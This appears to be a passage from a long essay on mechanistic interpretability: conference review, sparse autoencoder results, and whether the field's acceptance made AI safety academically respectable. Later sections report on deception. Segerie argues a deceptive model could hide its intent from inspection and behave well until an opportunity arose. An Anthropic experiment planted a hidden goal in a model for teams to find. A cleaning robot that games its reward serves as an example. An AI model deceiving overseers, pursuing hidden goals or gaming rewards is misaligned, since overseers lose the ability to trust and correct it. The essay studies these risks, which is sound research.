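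Conferences may still have influenced this work indirectly. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues reported that their results had become "substantially more negative" since their earlier forum post on the subject. They had hoped autoencoders would do better, and were discouraged that promising results kept disappearing when they looked harder for a strong alternative. They had set out to make the paper a single rigorous test. The prospect of writing a full paper may have improved the research, even though reviewers did not find the problem.

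### Casper's criticism

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, had called for this kind of comparison before Anthropic's paper came out. In May 2023 he discussed his series of blog posts, the "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence", on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research. Casper thought that interpretability researchers in the AI safety community were too isolated from related fields and too often judged an explanation by whether it seemed right to them.

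One of his examples was generating images that strongly excite a neuron, a technique Olah and others had used to study vision networks. Casper found that typical generated images were much harder to interpret than the ones they had published. When other researchers asked people to predict a neuron's response, ordinary photographs that excited the neuron were more helpful than the generated images.

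Casper also complained that researchers studied toy tasks without explaining how they had chosen them. They might have tried several tasks and reported the one that worked. A person can easily guess the algorithm for a toy task in advance, but engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program. He wrote that the community had talked for years about automating its analysis, but that researchers elsewhere who combine neural networks with symbolic programs might have made more progress.

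He thought the analysis of grokking left little room for doubt about how the network worked, and he praised the ablation tests in the paper on the indirect-object circuit. But he did not think either had produced a competitive tool for engineers. ICLR had accepted both papers, so its reviewers did not prevent the kind of research he was criticising.

Readers disputed some of Casper's points. One argued that generated images can show what a neuron actually responds to when photographs leave several possibilities open. Casper accepted this, but still thought it would have been better to test the technique on real tasks. Another reader thought full automation was too strict a standard because human judgement is so useful, and that it would be enough if human effort grew much more slowly than the size of the network.

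Casper suspected that mechanistic methods would do poorly when researchers tested them against alternatives, and for sparse autoencoders he was mostly right. His complaint about isolation is less true now, partly because he has since written papers with many of the people he criticised.

### What reviewers add and what they cost

The case for review is that it makes researchers do things they might otherwise skip, and baselines are the best example. Researchers who claim that a method is useful can expect a reviewer to ask whether something simpler works as well. In a comment on the DeepMind post, a participant in the 2023 MATS programme recalled that his group had compared several methods that year and found the difference in means excellent for both detection and steering. The results appeared only as one figure in a much longer paper. In hindsight, he thought they should have been a separate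 paper, which might have saved other researchers some work.

Reviewers can also ask for causal tests, but Bricken and colleagues included several without being asked. The evidence on citations is less encouraging. SAEBench relies heavily on probes, yet the version in ICML's proceedings cites nothing from before 2022. AxBench does cite NLP work on probes and interventions from as early as 2017, but its authors came from that tradition and did not need a reviewer to tell them about it.

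Critics of conference review worry that it steers researchers towards small tasks with a clear score. Karvonen and colleagues wanted every test in SAEBench to run automatically and take no more than one or two hours per autoencoder. This makes the benchmark practical, but most of its tests need concepts that already have labelled examples, which are a small part of what a language model represents. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can also miss what a researcher learns by examining features by hand.

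Another worry is that reviewers prefer new methods to replications and negative results, although ICML did accept a largely negative paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. Conferences are also often accused of encouraging work like the many sparse autoencoder designs that improved reconstruction slightly. But researchers pursued small improvements outside the conferences too. The Matryoshka design and at least two others first appeared on the Alignment Forum.

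The delay caused by review is easier to measure. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues) appeared as a preprint in January 2025, and TMLR published it in September. The delay did little harm because anyone could read the preprint in the meantime. Delay does more harm when researchers hold back their materials. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues promised to release their full set of autoencoders once peer review was complete.

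The conferences are also short of experienced reviewers. If each of the roughly 24,000 papers submitted to ICML in 2026 received three reviews, the conference needed about 72,000 reviews. The shortage probably lowers the quality of reviews. Reviewers often disagreed sharply about the ICLR submissions in Alice Rigg's spreadsheet, but that could also be because the field has no settled standards.

On balance, the case for review is stronger for claims that a method is useful than for exploratory work, because a reviewer can ask for a comparison and check whether it is fair. Review might have made Anthropic's exploratory paper *Towards Monosemanticity* shorter and more cautious, but the central weakness would probably have remained, because nobody, including the potential reviewers, had a good measure of success in 2023. Still, Distill's editors had suggested reserving review for important or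 controversial papers, and by that standard the paper was an obvious candidate.

### Why laboratories still publish their own work

AI labs continued to self-publish interpretability research after conferences began accepting it. Anthropic published its major results of 2025 on its own website, followed by the paper *Verbalizable Representations* in July 2026. DeepMind also used its own site to publish the technical paper on Gemma Scope 2, a collection of interpretability tools for its open models.

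Laboratories such as DeepMind and Anthropic do not need a conference to find readers. In the discussion of DeepMind's negative results, people were already praising Anthropic's latest papers on cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. One commenter liked how the papers simplified very large diagrams of a model's computation, and approved of Anthropic's willingness to adjust the results by hand. This was a kind of expert criticism, and it came much sooner than conference reviews would have.

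DeepMind also did not wait for reviewers before changing its research. The studies that Smith and colleagues cited alongside their own were recent preprints, and ICML was still four months away. The team trusted these preprints because it could judge the experiments itself and, in one case, because two of its members had helped run the experiments.

The people whose approval matters most to a large laboratory are therefore its own managers and a fairly small group of specialists, many of them at other laboratories. Conference acceptance matters more to people whose careers depend on credentials. SAEBench lists Gmail addresses and no institution for its two lead authors. Its acceptance at ICML gave them proof that strangers had judged their work. The division is not strict, since their co-authors included researchers at Anthropic and DeepMind.

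The main track is an incomplete record of the field. It omits some of the most influential results and some of the decisions to abandon a method. Without conference review, outsiders also have less protection when a laboratory studies its own models, because they may not have the access needed to repeat the work. Anonymous reviewers would usually lack that access too, but they could at least ask for more evidence.

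### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

A wider dispute about the field's goals became prominent in late 2025, and disappointment with sparse autoencoders contributed to it. Researchers with an ambitious view want to reverse engineer networks as completely and accurately as possible. At best, this would let them list everything a model represents and check that none of it is dangerous. Researchers with a pragmatic view start from a real problem, such as finding out why a model misbehaves, and judge a method by whether it helps more than the alternatives.

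Nanda has moved from the first view towards the second. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said he no longer expected to reverse engineer models fully and described interpretability as one useful tool among many. His view had shifted from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

Smith and colleagues had given the main argument for this in March. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, and Smith and colleagues were unsure whether one exists, so researchers cannot check directly whether they are getting closer to it. But if a method will eventually be good enough for something as hard as detecting a deceptive model, it should already make something new possible. Many goals may not need a complete explanation. Marks argued more bluntly that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should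 be useful already.

This inference can fail. A partial map of a network might be useless for every practical task until it is nearly complete, and researchers who dropped every method that lacked an early success would never find out. Simple methods may also work well today only because today's problems are easy. One participant in the DeepMind discussion accepted that researchers can often explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it, but thought this might not remain true.

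Another commenter objected that usefulness can be the wrong test of understanding. Suppose a model's concept of harmful intent differs slightly from the human one. A linear probe trained on human labels will find the human concept more accurately. An autoencoder might find the model's own concept, which would score worse on the benchmark but better predict what the model will do. The commenter suggested testing whether a method can predict a model's refusals, which would be fairer to both sides.

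Pragmatic researchers also disagree about which problems are worth solving. Marks thought that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value came from discovering problems nobody had anticipated. He was more interested in cases where people know what is wrong but lack the data to correct it. For example, a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. He and his colleagues had removed this reliance by deleting features, without using any examples labelled by gender. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common, since people could usually collect the data with some effort. Marks also conceded that deleting gendered words from the biographies had worked well too.

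*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* covers the unresolved problems more broadly. Its authors include people from Anthropic, DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and Tel Aviv University, among them Casper, Nanda, Geiger and Mor Geva. The version published in TMLR presents the field's purpose as both scientific and practical, which accommodates both camps. It groups the unsolved problems into improving the methods, working out how to apply them to particular goals, and dealing with the social and political questions the research raises. Smith and colleagues refer readers to it for a longer list of the faults of sparse autoencoders.

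Conference incentives do not clearly favour either camp. Reviewers like a defined task, a score and a comparison with other methods, which suits pragmatic research. But they also like new methods, and the pragmatic choice is often an existing one. AxBench found that prompting performed best at steering, but it also introduced a new method, and a paper that only recommended prompting might have been harder to publish. The most valuable practical work may also involve a company's private models, which makes it difficult for anyone else to check.

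Ambitious research does well at conferences when it is small enough to finish. The grokking paper explained one tiny network almost completely, and ICLR accepted it as an oral presentation. An attempt to explain a large model could take years and produce only partial results along the way. A company can wait that long, but a student who needs several papers for a doctorate has good reason to choose a smaller network or a benchmark.

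## Did acceptance make AI safety academically respectable?

The acceptance of mechanistic interpretability probably made AI safety slightly more respectable in universities. Other developments did more, and several of them came earlier.

The question combines three claims. The first is that academics came to respect mechanistic interpretability as a subject. The second is that they came to respect what motivates many of its researchers, the fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The third is that this respect helped other kinds of safety research, such as tests for dangerous abilities. Evidence for one claim may be only weak evidence for the others, since a professor can supervise a thesis on circuits and still regard AI catastrophe as science fiction.

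### Respect for the subject

Neel Nanda called the first mechanistic interpretability workshop a "lagging indicator" of academic legitimacy, meaning that the legitimacy had come first. He was advertising for submissions and had reason to be upbeat, but the growth in main-track papers and in the workshops since then supports his claim. He was talking about mechanistic interpretability, though, and did not claim that academics had come to share the field's worries about AI.

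Interpretability could keep its academic standing even if the safety community lost interest in it. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe expected that in this case many researchers might leave and some generous funding might disappear, but that others would continue because they want to understand the tools they use. Part of this has since happened. Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its mechanistic work in late 2025, while academics who had no part in founding the field are organising a week-long seminar on it for 2027.

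### How respect might spread

The usual argument for the other two claims starts with the appeal of the puzzles. A student with a background in mathematics can enjoy working out how a network adds two numbers without having any opinion about AI catastrophe. Her supervisor agrees to the project because good conferences publish such work. For the project, she reads papers by people who worry about AI, then meets some of them at workshops or on a fellowship. She may come to share their concern, and may then move to a different safety problem.

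There is reasonable evidence for the first step. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) criticised most of the arguments that interpretability reduces the risk from AI, but thought outreach was the best of them. Segerie, who teaches AI safety, described interpretability as a "honeypot" for junior researchers. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. The interpretability places in MATS, the safety fellowship, were among the hardest to get.

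An organiser of that round of ARENA objected in the comments on Segerie's post that the projects were meant to teach engineering, and that participants chose interpretability partly because they had spent so much time around people who worked on it. The organiser had also asked participants how their views on AI safety had changed. Their opinions of mechanistic interpretability had moved in both directions, but they had become much more uniformly positive about technical safety research as a whole.

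This is the closest thing to direct evidence that interpretability leads people towards safety, but it is weak. The organiser gave no numbers. People who enrol in a course on AI safety already take the arguments seriously enough to spend weeks on them, and they might have liked safety research more after any well-taught course. Interpretability is supposed to attract computer science students who have never heard of ARENA to safety, but nobody asked such students.

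Saphra and Wiegreffe noted that many members of the mechanistic interpretability community came to the field because they feared an AI catastrophe, rather than becoming interested in safety through interpretability. A count of researchers interested in both subjects will therefore include people who were worried about AI before they knew about interpretability.

Interpretability can also take people away from other safety research. Suppose that N people from outside the safety community take up interpretability because it is academically respectable, and that a fraction p of them later do other safety research. Suppose also that D people who would have done other safety research choose interpretability instead. The net gain to other safety research is

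pN − D.

As a hypothetical example, if 10% of 200 newcomers moved on, that would bring in 20 people. If interpretability also attracted 30 people who would otherwise have worked on other safety problems, the net loss would be 10. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but judging by the ARENA figures, the number of people diverted is probably not negligible. Segerie thought most of the recruits would do more good elsewhere, and regretted having steered too many people into interpretability himself.

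### What academics and funders report

The best testimony on how academics regard AI safety is in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalled that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment researchers as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra compared the old attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. She now calls the subject a "super, super hot topic" and thinks universities have no shortage of students for it.

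Krueger and Saphra both know university departments well, but neither is a converted sceptic. Krueger has long worked on risks from AI, and Saphra works on interpretability, so she probably meets students who are unusually interested in it. The article attributes the growing interest in safety to the spread of the idea that AI could transform society, and does not mention interpretability as a reason.

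The timing fits that explanation. Applications to MATS grew roughly twentyfold in three years, which is an average factor of

20^(1/3) ≈ 2.7

per year. The article appeared in late 2025, so the growth began at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. MATS trains people in many kinds of safety research, and some of its applicants were surely drawn by interpretability, but a twentyfold increase is more than one specialty is likely to explain. It is also a measure of what students want, which may be very different from what a hiring committee respects.

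Academic posts are stronger evidence, but they are few and hard to interpret. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, founded a centre there in 2016 to work on making AI compatible with human interests. This was four years before Olah's team introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability", so at least one leading university already supported research motivated by safety. Saphra's appointment as a professor at Boston University shows that a department values interpretability. But her research grew out of computational linguistics, and the department could hire her without accepting any argument about catastrophe.

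Most funding for AI safety research still comes from people who were convinced of its importance from the start. Coefficient Giving, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". Some of it goes to universities. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in the article. American federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, which is one reason safety organisations rely on private donors. If conference acceptance had made the safety motive respectable, one would expect public funders to have followed, but there is little sign of this in the United States.

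Britain may be different. A reader's comment on the Transformer article mentions a £15 million grant round by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which could reportedly afford only half the projects it wanted to support. If this is right, many academics were willing to apply for funding in the area. But the comment is unverified, and a government security institute has its own reasons to fund such research, so the grants would not show that it was persuaded by interpretability.

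Some of the old suspicion has also survived. Krueger has written that unsupported claims on LessWrong, the forum where much early mechanistic work appeared, lead some established academics to see its members as ignorant and overconfident. Publishing a result at NeurIPS separates it from the forum, but may not make the forum's other ideas any more respected. Distill's editors already doubted that journal publication changed how institutions regarded unusual work, and there is even less reason to expect publication to change how they regard an author's motives.

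### What happened first

If interpretability made safety respectable, the signs of respect for safety should mostly come after mechanistic papers became common. Many came before.

| Year | Safety, and AI more generally | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | ICLR includes an early paper on adversarial examples | |
| 2016 | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"; Russell's centre at Berkeley | |
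| 2017 | learning from human preferences appears at NeurIPS | |
| 2020 | NeurIPS lists AI safety as a subject area | *Zoom In* appears in Distill |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | papers begin to enter the main track |
| 2023 | public warnings by Hinton and Bengio | |
| 2024 | | first workshop under the field's name |
| 2025 | ICLR keynote on safe and secure AI | about 100 main-track papers |
| 2026 | serious incidents at AI laboratories | third workshop |

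An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. Given an image x that the network f classifies correctly, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is small enough that a person would notice nothing. This gave researchers a failure they could reproduce and a score they could improve, and by the end of the 2010s a large literature had grown up around it. Most of it had little to do with catastrophe. But it made the study of how AI systems fail a normal part of machine learning, well before mechanistic interpretability did.

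"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was a more deliberate attempt to make the subject respectable. The paper, by a group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described accidents that machine learning researchers could study with ordinary experiments. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or avoid looking at a mess so that it gets its reward for a clean room. Two of the co-authors, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, later worked on some of the earliest mechanistic papers. Some of the same people were therefore behind both routes into academic machine learning, so it is difficult to credit only one of them.

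Learning from human feedback took a safety idea furthest into the mainstream. A person compares two of a model's outputs, A and B, and a second network learns to give each a reward r so that

P(the person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If the rewards are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 2, the chance is about 88%. The model is then trained to produce high-reward outputs. Several of the researchers who presented this approach at NeurIPS in 2017 saw it as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used a version of it to train ChatGPT, and it became a standard technique.

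Researchers can adopt a method without adopting its original purpose. Thousands now use human feedback to make chatbots more helpful, and many have probably never thought of it as safety research, though it began that way. Sparse autoencoders and circuits may also become widely used without being seen as safety research.

### When the conferences named safety

By 2020, NeurIPS listed AI safety in its call for papers under "Social Aspects of ML", together with fairness and privacy. In 2019, it had listed fairness and privacy alphabetically among subjects such as game playing and object detection. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2021) listed interpretability with AI safety under the social heading.

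Papers for NeurIPS 2020 were due in June, three months after *Zoom In* came out and more than two years before mechanistic papers began to appear regularly in the main track. The acceptance of mechanistic papers therefore cannot have led NeurIPS to name AI safety. The order of events suggests that NeurIPS came to see interpretability as one of a group of social concerns that already included safety.

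The organisers had other reasons to think about such concerns in 2020. According to the NeurIPS (2021) ethics guidelines, the 2020 programme chairs asked every author to add a section on the consequences of their work for society, and set up a separate process to review papers that raised ethical questions. In 2021 they replaced the section with a checklist covering reproducibility, research ethics and social impact. Ethics reviewers could comment on a paper but not reject it, although the programme chairs could reject it in extreme cases.

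These changes made it normal for machine learning papers to discuss harm, whether or not the author cared about it. They also applied to every topic, so they reached far more researchers than mechanistic interpretability did.

By its 2023 conference, whose papers were due in autumn 2022, ICLR also grouped AI safety under "Social Aspects", the heading that the grokking paper used. Another ICLR call for papers listed "fairness, safety, privacy" in one entry and the interpretation of learned representations in another. A reviewer assigned to the second entry could judge a paper on circuits without thinking about safety. It is still unclear when ICML first named safety as a subject, so the comparison of dates depends on the other two conferences.

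A heading is a low standard for academic respectability, since authors use it to decide where to submit. "AI safety" can also mean keeping a robot from damaging itself, which is a much less contentious purpose than preventing a catastrophe.

### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

The effects of mechanistic papers and ChatGPT cannot be separated by date, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while NeurIPS was meeting in New Orleans with the ROME paper on its programme. Academics could then try a capable language model themselves, which gave them reason both to want to understand such models and to worry about them. Interest in interpretability and safety would therefore have grown together even if neither had influenced the other.

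Everyone in the field knew about ChatGPT, but mechanistic interpretability papers were still so rare at the main conferences in 2024 that most researchers could easily have missed them.

The warnings by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio addressed the motive more directly. Both had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. In May 2023 they signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A young academic who then said the same thing could point to two founders of the discipline, which gave her protection that no paper on induction heads could have provided.

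Bengio has since supported interpretability too, as one of five senior advisers on the survey by Barez and colleagues, which has "AI Safety" in its title. He was already famous and already worried about AI when he gave this support, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the claim were true.

The incidents at AI laboratories in 2026 came too late to explain what Krueger and Saphra described in 2025, but they make newer evidence harder to interpret. For example, a department that advertised a post in AI safety this autumn might have been reacting to the news.

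### Is the safety case optional?

Some people think conferences accepted mechanistic interpretability because reviewers could ignore its purpose. An announcement for a discussion of Segerie's post called the field by far the most popular area of AI safety research, because the work is tractable and easy to teach, appeals to people who like mathematics, and can be published in ordinary scientific venues. It then asked whether the field was useless.

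The abstracts of the five early main-track papers fit this view, since none gives AI safety as a reason for the work. The ROME paper starts with how models store facts, and the grokking paper with abilities that emerge suddenly. The two papers on circuits start with gaps in earlier circuits research. The sparse autoencoder paper comes closest, mentioning the hope of making models more transparent and easier to steer. Nanda had discussed safety in the forum version of his grokking work, but the paper's abstract gives no sign of that interest.

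This is a small sample of early papers, and abstracts leave out a lot. Their authors may have discussed safety in the introduction, and may have left it out of the abstract for lack of space rather than fear of reviewers. But as a commenter on Segerie's post pointed out, many machine learning researchers find almost any argument about long-term impact too speculative to discuss. An author who knows this has good reason to begin with a question reviewers already care about.

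Some people also defend interpretability without appealing to safety. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to the view that AI is engineering, and that engineers should care about results instead of "understanding". A milder version of this view is that it is more efficient for now to keep improving models and leave the theory for later. The essay argues that even people who believe this should hope other researchers bet on the opposite approach. A reviewer could agree that interpretability has scientific value on these grounds, but the argument gives them no evidence about catastrophic risk.

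By 2026, though, academics could state the safety motive openly. Barez and colleagues ask in the abstract of their survey whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Twelve of the survey's 17 listed affiliations are universities or academic research institutes, including Oxford, MIT and the Technion. Bereska and Gavves had already put AI safety in the title of their 2024 review, which TMLR published. Neither example shows that a main-track reviewer would welcome the motive, because researchers can openly choose a survey's purpose, which they often don't do for an experiment.

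At NeurIPS itself, work that people recognise as safety research was still scarce in 2025, at least to one visitor. Boris the Brave, in *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, guessed that about half a dozen posters in the main programme were specifically about safety, or 0.1% of the total. He had a professional interest in finding them, since he had just joined a research organisation called Timaeus and was presenting a poster at the mechanistic interpretability workshop. He found the workshop lively, and added that apparently few people at the conference knew what AGI stood for. (It stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

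If mechanistic papers had the same share of NeurIPS as of the three conferences together, there were about

0.009 × 5,290 ≈ 48

of them that year. That is eight times his figure for safety. He evidently did not count most of them as safety research, though he is the kind of person who would have been pleased to. On his impression, interpretability had been accepted at NeurIPS on a scale that safety had not.

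It was only an impression, and he warned readers that nobody could report on the conference accurately. His count must also have left out many papers that others would include, such as those on attacks against chatbots or on learning from human feedback. A shortage of safety posters may also reflect how little safety researchers submit as much as it reflects reviewers' taste. Krueger once asked people outside academia why they did not publish at machine learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

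Invited talks are another measure of respectability, and AI safety did well on it without help from interpretability. In 2025 ICLR invited Dawn Song of Berkeley, who was known for her work in computer security, to give a keynote on building safe and secure AI. At NeurIPS the same year, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in a keynote that AI could break society and asked the audience to choose their research with this in mind. The organisers of both conferences were willing to present the subject to thousands of people, and both chose a speaker from an already respectable field.

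### Doubts within the safety community

If mechanistic interpretability does little for safety, its success at conferences could harm safety research by drawing students and money away from more useful work. Segerie gave the most detailed version of this argument in August 2023.

One of his targets was enumerative safety, a plan to list all the features in a model and look for dangerous ones. He thought this could not work because danger is not a property of single features. A feature that responds to guns may show only that the model can recognise a gun. The abilities people worry about, such as skill at hacking, belong to the whole system. Some features that would let a model detect that it was being tested, such as one for today's date, are also useful for innocent tasks, so removing them would make the model worse.

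Segerie was also sceptical that researchers could use interpretability to catch a model that was deceiving them. He cited a scale of eight levels of interpretability by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher. Only levels seven and eight would help against deception, and Segerie thought the field had reached level two. A deceptive model might not be thinking about deception when someone looked inside it, and might simply behave well until it had an opportunity to do otherwise. Segerie expected that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a model, its researchers would have found it mostly by prompting the model.

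He added that a complete explanation would not be enough either. People fully understand how an atomic bomb works, and it is still dangerous.

Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, disagreed strongly in a comment on the post. He argued that nobody can list the uses of a breakthrough in advance. Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits, and people who studied electricity before they understood it could not have described a power grid. He thought the prospect of a more principled understanding of deep learning was reason enough to do the research. The reply was that this would justify almost any research programme, and that the only way to choose between programmes is to examine their particular difficulties. Ngo conceded that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

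Ngo and Segerie disagree about how to choose research whose benefits are far away, and conferences mostly select papers in line with Ngo's view. Reviewers are asked to judge whether a result is new and sound, but not whether it will help to control a much more powerful system in ten years. Acceptance by NeurIPS is therefore almost no evidence against Segerie's view.

Later evidence has partly supported each of them. In an update to his post, Segerie wrote that he had become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods for steering models, though he still thought the community had its priorities wrong. But sparse autoencoders then did badly in several of the comparisons published in 2025.

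They did better in an experiment that Nanda described to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with links to effective altruism. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most teams eventually succeeded, and one that could use a sparse autoencoder won easily. Interpretability had helped with a real safety task, but the teams knew that there was something to find, and people had put the goal there. Nanda no longer expects interpretability to prove that a model is not deceptive, and doubts that anything else will.

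Barez and colleagues are similarly cautious. They write that many mechanistic studies have a safety motive, but that it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to address the failures that behavioural tests miss. Among the risks of using interpretability for safety, they list false confidence and neglect of other approaches. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* instead argues against the pragmatic style of research. One objection in the discussion of it is that the studies that survive comparison with simpler methods may be those that improved a score, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model.

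Some critics distrust the pursuit of respectability. Segerie worried about "safety washing", meaning safety research that mainly serves to make a company's other work look legitimate. An academic field that publishes alongside the company's researchers would make this easier. He also quoted a post about the closure of the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace for the safety community. Its author believed that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were really trying to "make AI Alignment seem legit", and that good people could tell and felt deceived. If that is right, seeking academic approval could reduce trust in alignment research.

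Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided". He attributes it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of the grantmakers who share them. By his account, private funders and one company could have produced much of the growth without academic approval, with professors and conferences following because the students and the money were there.

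### The world without acceptance

Most of the professors who take the safety motive seriously today would probably do so even if ROME and the papers after it had never entered the main track and mechanistic interpretability had stayed on laboratory websites and forums. NeurIPS would still have listed AI safety as a subject in 2020. Language model researchers would still use human feedback, and ChatGPT and the warnings by Hinton and Bengio would still have changed how academics talked about AI.

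The difference would be greatest for students and supervisors who work on language models. Without acceptance, some of them would have lost a project that satisfied both a thesis committee and a safety fellowship, and a few professors who now supervise such projects would have had less contact with people who worry about AI. Acceptance probably made it easier for these groups to admit to a safety motive, but there are no surveys or hiring records to quantify this.

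Acceptance could have helped or hurt other safety research. Without a respectable subject to fund in universities, donors might have spent more on testing models or on governance, and some of the students who chose to study circuits might have joined that work. Others would have taken ordinary machine learning jobs and never thought about safety again. The net effect depends on pN and D, and the 14 interpretability projects at ARENA could count toward either.
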